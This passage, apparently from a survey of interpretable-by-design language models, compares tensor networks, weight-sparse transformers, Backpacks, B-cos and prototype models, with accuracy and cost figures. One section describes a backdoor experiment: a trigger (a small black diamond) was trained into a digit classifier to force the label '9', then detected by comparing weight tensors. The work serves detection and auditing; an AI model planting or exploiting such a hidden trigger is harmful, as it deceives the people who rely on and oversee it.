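They applied the method to a three-layer network trained on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. Removing about 70% of the network's internal dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it slightly. By their measure of effective size, the connections had between 2 and 13 dimensions. Analysing each layer separately gave between 83 and 229, which means that much of the simplicity shows only when the layers are analysed together.

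The network was also far closer to linear than expected for a polynomial of degree eight. In the first two layers, about 90% of the interaction matrices' size came from multiplying an input by a constant, which is a linear operation. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's main eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. The remaining multiplications were still essential, since a purely linear model reached only 23% accuracy.

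Even in this network, a few terms were not always enough to explain a prediction. For one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the largest positive contribution came from a feature for 9. A long tail of negative features reduced the logit for 9 to slightly below the logit for 3. The largest term alone would have predicted the wrong digit.

The abstract says that the polynomial networks match the accuracy of their ordinary counterparts, but the paper's own results show a consistent gap.

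| Layers | Deep bilinear network | ReLU network | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

The bilinear network needed four layers to match a two-layer ReLU network. Dooms and colleagues also found that ReLU networks benefited from more passes through the data, while bilinear networks sometimes did not. This difference would matter most when training data is scarce.

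### Comparing two networks from their weights

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculate how similar two tensor networks are, again one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron in the first network multiplies w·x by v·x, and a neuron in the second multiplies w′·x by v′·x. Their overlap is proportional to

(w·w′)(v·v′) + (w·v′)(v·w′)

The second product is there because swapping a neuron's two factors doesn't change its output. Combining these overlaps with the output weights gives a small table for the layer, which replaces the ordinary dot product in the next layer's calculation. The final result is a score between −1 and 1. The amount of computation grows with the number of layers instead of the number of terms.

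Two single-layer networks score 1 exactly when they compute the same function up to a positive constant. In deeper networks, a score of 1 still guarantees this, but a low score doesn't prove that the functions differ. For example, suppose one network computes x1² and x2² and then multiplies them, while another computes x1 × x2 and then squares it. Both compute x1²x2², but the layer-by-layer method gives them a similarity of zero because their first layers have no overlap. Averaging over every possible order of the inputs would remove the error, but it would require writing out the full tensor.

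One test of the method involved a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when it sees a particular trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network on SVHN, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labeling those images "9". The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The researchers compared versions of the network saved before and after the change. The table shows how much more similar versions from the same period were than versions from different periods.

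| What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensors, for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The tensors showed a change that was barely visible on the clean images, and comparing them digit by digit pointed to the 9. This is a benefit of weight-level exactness, since an auditor wouldn't normally know the trigger. But the auditor would need a clean earlier version of the network, and the comparison doesn't reveal what the trigger looks like. The network also had only one layer, so its whole polynomial was small enough to write out anyway.

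One version of the score equals the similarity of two networks' outputs averaged over random Gaussian inputs. Using random inputs helps expose behaviour that ordinary data never triggers, but it also counts differences on inputs that no user would supply.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tried the method on their two-layer language model, which has 2.9 million parameters and no MLPs. Across 101 versions saved during training, tensor similarity showed several distinct stages, while the other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest. They did not work out what the model had learned at each stage, and they acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting a change than at finding the components responsible.

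### From exact to understood

In very small models, people can read some rules directly from the weights. *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages*, a 2026 project proposal, describes a model trained on an artificial language. The table that links each word directly to the next one showed that "alice" usually comes before "sees". The language also had four skip-trigram rules, such as "beach … big" followed by "at". Two of them appeared as positive entries in the attention scores. The other two appeared as negative entries, which became positive when multiplied by a negative OV entry, so a search for high attention scores would have missed them.

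Larger models have been harder to interpret this way. Riggs, who co-authored the paper on tensor similarity, later wrote that he could not yet interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, so he could not present the design as a safe alternative. He was still struggling with a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks. This is one researcher's report, and he said that very few people were working on the problem. But he supports the design and had the best available tools, so his report is strong evidence that exact arithmetic alone doesn't make a language model understandable.

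Part of the difficulty is that the mathematics doesn't specify what to look for. *Black Boxes for Low-Stakes, Interpretable AI for High-Stakes*, a post from May 2026, argues that tensor networks let researchers define any computation, but that nobody yet knows how to define a feature, a circuit or simplicity. Tarasov and colleagues similarly note that the factors in a tensor decomposition of a language model do not automatically correspond to topics, grammatical roles or other meaningful categories. For example, the method that Dooms and colleagues used relies on perpendicular directions because they are convenient to compute with, but the concepts in a language model may not be perpendicular.

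If researchers find a good definition of simplicity, they could train tensor transformers to satisfy it. The same post warns that such constraints could make the models less efficient. Riggs's 4% estimate covers only the polynomial form, so a tensor transformer that people could understand might need considerably more computation.

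## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

One way a model can be simple is for each part to connect to only a few others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models this way by setting nearly all the weights to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models.

Neurons still apply an activation function, heads still use softmax, and RMSNorm still rescales the residual stream, so the logits have no fixed formula, unlike those of a tensor transformer. But the sum inside each part is much shorter. In an ordinary model with a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, a neuron adds up 2,048 weighted inputs before applying its activation function. In a sparse model, each neuron has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).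 Anyone with the weights can list these connections, and the list is the same for every input. The design therefore has weight-level exactness for each small step of the computation, but not for the whole model.

Gao and colleagues hoped that this would also give the parts clearer meanings. A neuron in a dense model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Spreading a concept takes many connections, so limiting the number of connections should favor keeping each concept in one place.

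### Training on a shrinking budget of weights

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers. They learned from Python code that OpenAI's larger models had generated. Each training step works as follows:

1. The optimiser updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each matrix, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. If a tiny matrix held 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 and could keep two, it would keep 0.9 and −0.6.
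3. The next step begins from what is left. A weight that the program has set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough.

All the weights in each matrix can be nonzero at the start of training. The number allowed to be nonzero then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The same limit applies to the embedding table and the output weights. Activations are limited less strictly. At most points in the network, only the largest quarter of the values are kept and the rest are set to zero.

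Gao and colleagues left one part of the model dense, a table they added that scores every possible next token given the current one, like the table that makes up a transformer with no layers. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning, and the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

### Cutting the model down to a circuit

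A circuit is the set of parts that carries out one behaviour. To look for circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to work out from earlier code whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They measured the size of a circuit by counting its nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one coordinate and writes to another is therefore a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

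For each task, the researchers give every node an on-off switch and train the switches while the weights stay fixed. Training rewards good performance on the task and penalises the number of nodes left on. A node that is off outputs its average value over the training data rather than zero (mean ablation), so it carries no information about the current input. The aim is to find the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, or about an 86% probability for the right answer. The researchers ran this search 256 times with different settings for each pair of model and task.

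At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. The researchers also ran the reverse test, replacing only the circuit's activations with their averages and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The pruned circuit only approximates the model, because freezing a node at its average discards whatever that node contributed on a given input, and the circuit only has to match a target loss. The list of edges from which the researchers cut the circuit, however, is exact.

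### Quotation marks and brackets

The first circuit that Gao and colleagues describe closes strings, and it has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to decide where to look and the second neuron's output as the thing to copy. At the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

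Suppose the second neuron's signal is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere. If the head gives 95% of its attention to the opening mark, it writes 0.95 or −0.95, and the sign determines the answer.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel detects open brackets. An attention head attends evenly to the text, so it outputs the average of that channel, which indicates how deeply the list is nested. A later head turns this average into a yes-or-no answer by responding only above a threshold.

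Averaging is an unreliable way to count, so the researchers used the circuit to predict how the model would fail. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05, and the model should close it with one bracket instead of two. A stray open bracket in a comment before the flat list should cause the opposite error, since two brackets in 12 tokens average 0.17.

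Both failures occurred. The long lists caused errors in the pruned circuit, the complete model, and dense models of similar ability. Successful predictions about new inputs are better evidence of understanding than a small circuit is, because the search for small circuits could not have produced them by itself.

The third circuit tracks the type of a variable. In code that begins "current = set()", one head copies the variable's name to the position of "set()". When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that position and copies the type. The researchers believe the model works this way, but they traced this circuit less completely than the other two.

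The table shows how many edges connect each circuit's main components to the whole network, including edges that the task does not need.

| Task | Main components | All their edges | Could someone find the circuit without examples of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 4 | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Probably |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out of the description | Probably not |
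| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | Perhaps not |

The researchers chose these three of the 20 tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions. Some nodes also carried information in the size of their activation, as the nesting measure does, so an explanation has to cover how strongly they activate as well as when. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

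### Circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks that involved matching pronouns to names. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

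Drori then ran the pruning program on a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. With thousands of nodes to choose from, the program can apparently create a circuit by deleting nodes whose effects used to cancel.

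Circuits for real tasks had similar problems. One head attended to the person's name in the full model but spread its attention evenly in the pruned one. Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. In another test, the model read sentences with two names and had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Drori pruned it 100 times on sentences where the genders differed. Many of the resulting circuits had learned to pick the pronoun that didn't match the second person, so they failed on almost every same-gender sentence.

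Normalisation was partly responsible, because pruning removes most of what the model writes to the residual stream and the final normalisation then scales up what remains. A weak signal that was one of many in the full model can therefore determine the answer in the pruned one. Drori fixed the normalisation divisor at its value in the full model, which made the circuits much larger but did not always make them generalise better.

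Most of these tests set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, because that gave smaller circuits. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for simple pronoun matching. Gao and colleagues used averages but concede that their circuits would fail a stricter test that replaces deleted nodes' values with values from random training text. So the 16-fold figure needs checking with a better pruning method. This criticism concerns the pruning, which doesn't affect how few connections a sparse model has.

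### Explaining one weight at a time

One way to avoid pruning is to study the weights directly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule can tell when a given weight matters:

1. They set one weight to zero and found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most.
2. They showed these places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions.
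3. They removed the weight everywhere except where a rule applied, and measured how much of the damage this undid. They then restored it only where the rule did not apply.

A good rule identifies where in the text a weight matters, and it may apply to no more than half of the text. After the weight is removed, restoring it only where the rule applies must undo at least 75% of the increase in loss, and restoring it everywhere else must undo at most 25%. One weight in the OpenAI model mattered only at the words "import" and "from". Removing it raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it at those two words undid all of the increase, and restoring it everywhere else undid none.

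The researchers tested each rule on the text that produced it, then on new text, and finally on ten further samples, where the average score had to be reliably high. The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
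| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, but the strictest test supports only 10 to 15%. Sparse models still do far better than dense ones. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the rules, but the rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between those language models.

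The method can also divide a neuron that already seems to make sense into parts. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits.

Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable rule. Some of them may have roles that the method can't express, since its rules depend only on nearby tokens and cannot easily describe a state such as being inside a string. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most of the parameters in a sparse model are accounted for, because the zeros need no explanation. By that count, though, adding zeros would make any model look better explained.

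### Wider models and where scaling stalls

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduces both circuit size and loss. If the width doubles, each neuron has on average half as many connections, so they are easier to trace. The loss falls because training can select the model's connections from a larger set.

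Doubling the width roughly quadruples the size of each matrix. The extra entries are all zeros, but ordinary hardware still has to process them, so a better balance between capability and clarity takes much more computation.

Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally enlarged the circuits. Many neurons also stopped responding to any input, which wasted part of the added width. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives tens of millions of nonzero weights as the point where interpretability becomes hard to preserve.

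Even if scaling works, circuits for complex behaviour may be too large for people to read, so researchers may need AI to interpret them. Gao and colleagues also consider the worse possibility that capable models do some things in ways that have no simple description.

### A cost of 100 to 1,000 times

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as dense models of equal ability. The attention-only design needed about twice as much. At 100 times the computation, a training run that takes one month for a dense model would take more than eight years for a sparse one on the same chips. If the usual scaling exponents held over this wide a range, a sparse model given the same computation as a dense one would have a loss 26 to 36% higher if the factor is 100, and 41 to 59% higher if it is 1,000.

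Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. A modern GPU does most of its arithmetic in special circuits that multiply large solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in these circuits and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form solid blocks, so the chip must either multiply all the zeros too or use its slower circuits. Using the slower circuits saves time only when less than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Some GPUs can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, with two zeros in every group of four weights, but this at most doubles the speed.

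Training has further obstacles. The program needs an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which weights to keep. The optimiser also stores running averages for all of them. Early in training, most of the model's weights are still nonzero. The researchers wrote faster software for some of these operations but could not use all of it in training.

They believe that better software and training methods could make sparse models considerably more efficient, and they suggest combining sparse weights with experts (blocks of weights, of which a model uses only a few for each token). But a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra space for wiring, because any number in memory might have to reach any multiplier. They therefore think sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones, and they call them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". In a later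 post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao wrote of a "terrible cost" and called having to train a new model a downside, which the team accepted because the circuits were so clean.

*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations when training data is limited and must be reused. The sparsity level was chosen for efficiency, and the models did not have to be interpretable. Fewer operations shorten training only if the hardware can skip the zeros.

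### Bridges to a dense model

Since sparse models require too much compute to replace dense ones, Gao and colleagues tried using them to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model with the same number of layers, and connected the two with bridges before every attention layer and MLP. Each bridge contains one map that converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and another that does the reverse.

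Training adjusts each map to predict the other model's stream accurately. It also uses hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, with the aim that they make the same predictions as the dense model. If this works, the two models compute similar things at each layer, and a change to a readable node in the sparse model corresponds to a change in the dense one.

The researchers tested this on two nodes. The first represented the type of quotation mark in a four-layer sparse model. They gave the model a string that began with a double mark, calculated how the node would change if the mark were single, and used the bridge to apply that change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. The second node indicated whether a line of code should end in a colon. Changing it also had the intended effect on the dense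 model, but the effect was weaker.

These results are preliminary, since they come from two hand-picked nodes and one small dense model. A bridge is also approximate, so it reintroduces the fidelity gap that built-in interpretability is supposed to remove. The sparse model still has to be trained, and Gao and colleagues propose to limit the compute this takes by training a bridged model only on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. They also want to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in larger dense models.

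### Making an existing model sparse

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work without a separate model by replacing each weight matrix of a trained model with the product of two sparse matrices. A new set of units sits between the two matrices, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs.

They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, leaving about 27 million nonzero weights. The loss was 3.90 at first and fell to 3.44 after they fine-tuned those weights. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, over 99% fewer than the 2.9 billion used to train the sparse model from scratch. On two of four tasks, circuits from the two models were about equally small. On the other two, removing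 the circuit hurt the decomposed model's performance but barely hurt that of the model trained from scratch.

However, about 32% of the weights were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in the sparsest OpenAI models, and the comparison doesn't show that decomposition would work at 0.1%. The rival model was also weak, since it had no limit on activations and was trained on less than a tenth as much text as OpenAI's training set contains. In larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, the researchers replaced only a single matrix.

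The product of the sparse matrices only approximates the original. To see whether this mattered, Yan and colleagues also split one GPT-2 matrix into two factors that reproduced it exactly. Those factors were dense, and the resulting circuits needed more edges to achieve the same effect, so the approximate version was easier to trace. However, a different starting point or sample of text can produce different units in the approximate version.

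### Sparse attention and sparse activations

Restricting attention between tokens reduces capability much less than restricting the weights. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models to attend to as few earlier tokens as possible while keeping the loss near a set target. In OLMo-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, only 0.44% of the possible links between tokens remained active. The loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, which corresponds to 30 to 42% more training computation at the usual scaling-law exponents. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges between heads and MLPs. The weights inside each head and MLP stayed dense, so the method simplifies the connections between components but not the components themselves.

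*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits activations instead. Each MLP in its five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active may fire at each position. The MLP's output is then exactly a sum of at most eight fixed vectors, though which eight depends on the input.

To test whether the neurons made sense, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, where random guessing would score 50%. The dense model reached that loss with 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the sparse model. Software that skips inactive neurons could keep the sparse model's MLP computation to about four times the dense model's, compared with 100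 times or more for models with sparse weights. But these are tiny models trained on children's stories, and the circuits were found by setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's doubts apply to them too.

The model was also used to test methods that explain a network after training, because its true parts are known. A sparse autoencoder trained on one of its MLPs should recover the vectors that the neurons write, but the average cosine similarity between each of these vectors and the closest recovered one was only 0.47. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the whole MLP instead of reconstructing only its output, reached 0.71.

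## Models whose output is a weighted sum of vectors

Most of the designs so far change the layers throughout a network. A more modest approach simplifies only the last step. A transformer computes a set of weights from the text, and the model uses them to form a weighted sum of fixed vectors, then applies the output weights to that sum. The sum is easy to decompose exactly, but the network that computes its weights is still as hard to explain as any other.

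### Sense vectors

The main example is the Backpack. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every token in the vocabulary 16 fixed vectors, which they call sense vectors. The logits at position i are

logits(i) = Σ_j Σ_s α_s(i, j) · W_U·c_s(j)

Here c_s(j) is sense vector s of the token at position j, W_U is the output weight matrix, and α_s(i, j) is a weight. A transformer computes these weights from the text up to position i. They are never negative and, for each sense, sum to one across positions, like an attention pattern. A small separate network produces the sense vectors from the token alone, so they can be stored in a table after training.

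Suppose the text contains the word "science", which for simplicity has only two sense vectors, and the output weights for "fiction" are (2, 1). The table shows how much "science" adds to the logit of "fiction" in two texts.

| Sense vector | Score for "fiction" | Weight in text A | Contribution in A | Weight in text B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
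| (−0.5, 0.4) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.06 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.44 | | 0.2 |

The scores are the same in both texts, and only the weights differ. A sense vector's scores therefore have weight-level exactness, while the full sum has per-input exactness. With 512 tokens of context, each logit is a sum of up to 8,192 terms.

No normalisation follows the sum, so nothing rescales the terms afterwards. Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, found that a Backpack was harder to keep stable during training than a transformer, and they attributed this to the missing normalisation.

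Each of a word's sense vectors gives high scores to a different set of words, but these sets don't correspond to dictionary meanings. For "science", one sense gives high scores to "fiction", another to "replication" and "citation", and a third to "settled". A sense with the same number often plays a similar role across many words. Sense 12, for example, gives high scores to related words, and sense 3 to likely next fragments. Hewitt and colleagues based these descriptions on the highest-scoring words, and they note that every sense also scores the rest of the vocabulary. Using more senses per token made a smaller model more capable, with perplexity falling from 38.6 with one sense to 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64.

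### Editing a word everywhere

The transformer that computes the weights does not take the stored sense vectors as input, so changing a sense vector does not change the weights. In the example, deleting the first sense of "science" lowers the logit of "fiction" by exactly 1.5 in text A and 0.5 in text B. In an ordinary transformer, deleting a component can change the logit by a different amount than the component contributed, because later layers may compensate for the deletion (self-repair). Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (*Differential Backpack Language Models*, 2026) removed senses from trained models and found that the attributions predicted the results exactly.

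Hewitt and colleagues used this property to reduce gender bias. They noticed that sense 10 of many job titles, such as "nurse" and "CEO", favoured the stereotypical pronoun. They measured bias by dividing the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, so an unbiased model would score 1. Deleting sense 10 from the job titles lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and turning it down by an amount learned for each job lowered it to 2.16. A comparable edit to an ordinary transformer's embeddings only reduced its ratio from 7.02 to 6.72. The bias that remained after sense 10 was deleted must have come from other terms in the sum. The test used only simple prompts with one job title each.

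They also replaced the direction for "Apple" with the direction for "HP" in every sense of "MacBook". The edited model then continued a sentence about the MacBook by describing HP's computing strategy. The edit applies in every context, but it changes only what "MacBook" contributes. If the text also mentions the iPhone, the senses of "iPhone" can still raise the logit of "Apple".

A small Backpack may help correct a larger model. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) fine-tunes a Backpack's sense vectors on examples of desired behaviour, then uses the change in its predictions to adjust those of GPT-J, an ordinary model 35 times larger. The paper concludes that the Backpack was easier to adapt than GPT-J and that combining the two carried the improvement over to GPT-J.

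### The price of a Backpack

Hewitt and colleagues built their largest Backpack around a transformer with 124 million parameters, and the sense vectors added another 46 million. It needed 37% more parameters to match the loss of a plain 124-million-parameter transformer. It did better on LAMBADA but worse on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, where it scored 76.3% against the transformer's 81.9%. Sun and Hewitt also gave their Backpack extra parameters, but its loss was still slightly higher than the transformer's. Skianis and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of parameters, which shows more clearly how much capability the design loses.

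| Training text | Backpack's parameters | Transformer's parameters | Backpack's perplexity | Transformer's perplexity | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 170 million | 124 million | 20.1 | 20.2 | −0.2% |
| Chinese characters | 134 million | 104 million | 9.18 | 8.87 | 1.6% |
| Wikipedia articles | 70 million | 70 million | 24.60 | 21.09 | 5.0% |
| English web pages | 350 million | 350 million | 20.48 | 18.02 | 4.4% |

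At the usual scaling exponents, the gap at 350 million parameters corresponds to a compute multiplier of 1.9 to 2.4.

Most of this gap in capability comes from the parameters that the sense vectors take up. At 70 million parameters, the Backpack had room for only eight transformer layers, while the standard model had 14. A standard model with eight layers had a perplexity of 23.38, much closer to the Backpack's 24.60. Skianis and colleagues also put an MLP after the sum, which ruins the exact decomposition. This closed only 18% of the gap, so the linear sum itself accounts for little of it.

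Allowing negative weights recovered more of the gap. In an ordinary Backpack, the context can give a sense zero weight but can't subtract it. The modified version computes two attention patterns for each sense and subtracts a multiple of one from the other. In a sentence about finance, for example, the river sense of "bank" got a weight of −0.50. Perplexity fell to 23.52 at 70 million parameters and 19.96 at 350 million, while training became 12 to 16% slower. The decomposition is still exact but a little harder to read, because a sense that normally raises a word's logit lowers it when the weight is negative.

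No one appears to have published a matched comparison of Backpacks and transformers above 350 million parameters. Hewitt and colleagues called it fundamentally uncertain whether Backpacks would keep up at larger sizes. Some later projects build on existing models. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) starts its English Backpacks from GPT-2 models of several sizes. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) adds sense vectors to an already trained model. After further training on translated sentences in four languages, those vectors matched a sentence to its translation 98.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the vectors carry meaning, but it doesn't test whether they account for the model's predictions.

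### Credit for each word of the input

B-cos language models have no fixed dictionary of vectors. Instead, the whole network acts on each input as one linear map, which gives every input token an exact share of the output. An ordinary network comes close to this if one freezes its nonlinear factors, but its biases leave a constant that belongs to no token. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, removed all the biases from BERT and two related models. They also replaced each linear operation with one that rewards alignment between a unit's weights and its input:

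output = ŵ·x × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the unit's weight vector scaled to length one, cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between x and ŵ, and B is a setting, usually 1.5 in these models. The input (3, 4) has length 5. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction, so its cosine is 1 and it outputs 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs 3 × √0.6 = 2.32, where an ordinary unit would output 3. To produce a strong output, a unit must therefore learn weights that closely match a pattern in its input. Wang and colleagues expected this to concentrate the credit on relevant words.

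For this input, the poorly aligned unit is the same as a linear unit with weights (0.775, 0). Multiplying each layer's linear map by the next gives one map for the whole network. A token's attribution is its embedding multiplied by the matching part of that map, and the attributions add up to the score of the predicted class. As in Golden's frozen models, the map is valid for only one input.

The models classify text but do not generate it. Their accuracy was within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuned BERT at identifying news topics and hate speech. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.06% to 89.85%, and a long extra phase of pretraining raised it to 91.75%.

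Wang and colleagues tested the explanations by masking the words that each explanation ranked highest. On news topics, this lowered the B-cos model's probability for its predicted class by 64 percentage points on average, compared with 52 for the best method applied to ordinary BERT. Part of the difference may come from the model, because masking the top words has a larger effect on a model that relies on fewer words. The gap was smaller when LIME, a popular method that works with any classifier, was applied to the same B-cos model, where it reached 58 points.

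Five graduate students rated explanations of 50 predictions on a scale from 1 to 5. They found the B-cos explanations easier to understand than those of three other methods and agreed with them more, and both differences were statistically significant. But agreement shows that an explanation matches what people expect, not that it is faithful, since a faithful explanation of a badly reasoned prediction should get a low rating.

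The alignment pressure can make a model rely more on misleading cues. In the hate-speech data, annotators labelled 49% of the test examples containing the word "black" as toxic. The ordinary model labelled 53% of them as toxic, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 labelled 57%, and one with B = 2.5 labelled 74%.

### Prototypes and a remainder

Attributions to words don't show which training data shaped a prediction. PRISM, a design that Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present in *Prototype Language Models*, tries to show this with prototypes, which are vectors that training pulls towards clusters of similar examples. The model makes each prediction in four steps:

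1. A transformer reads the text and produces a final vector z, as usual.
2. The model compares z with every prototype and keeps the most similar ones. The largest models keep at most 32 out of 16,384.
3. It multiplies each of these prototypes by its similarity to z and adds the results.
4. It subtracts this sum from z and keeps the difference, r, as a remainder.

The logits are then

logits = W_U·r + Σ_k a_k · W_U·p_k

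where p_k is a prototype and a_k is its similarity to z, which can't be negative. As with sense vectors, each prototype has a fixed list of scores for the whole vocabulary. One of them responds to phrases like "The Riverwalk in San" and favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". A language model wrote the prototypes' labels after training, whereas Steerling-8B, a related model, sums over named concepts.

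The remainder would make the sum exact even with random prototypes, so the important measure is how much of the prediction the prototypes account for. In a 124-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, deleting the remainder raised the loss from 1.25 to 1.89, while deleting the prototypes raised it to 9.33. The prototypes account for most of the prediction, but the increase of 0.64 from deleting the remainder is large. Keeping 64 prototypes for each prediction instead of 16 reduced that increase to 0.20, but left four times as many terms to read.

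The remainder also complicates editing. If someone deletes a prototype and lets the model recompute r, the remainder absorbs the prototype's contribution and the logits don't change. Ley and colleagues therefore edit the logits directly and hold the remainder fixed. To suppress sexual content, they picked 86 prototypes by their highest-scoring words and subtracted five times their contributions. This is stronger than deletion because it makes the prototypes count against the words they normally favour. A language model rated the results for sexual content on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while its rating of text quality hardly changed.

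The model represents the training examples nearest to a prototype much as it represents the current text, but this similarity does not show that they caused the prediction. Showing that would require retraining the model without them, which Ley and colleagues leave to future work.

### How close PRISM comes to a dense model

Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary dense models at four sizes. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests after training on 10 billion tokens. The last column comes from the perplexities they report.

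| Training text | Parameters | Dense model's accuracy | PRISM's accuracy | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.23% | 42.91% | 3.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.20% | 44.88% | 4.4% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.35% | 45.22% | 4.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.89% | 48.95% | 1.7% |
| Nemotron | 1.6 billion | 49.67% | 47.32% | 5.3% |

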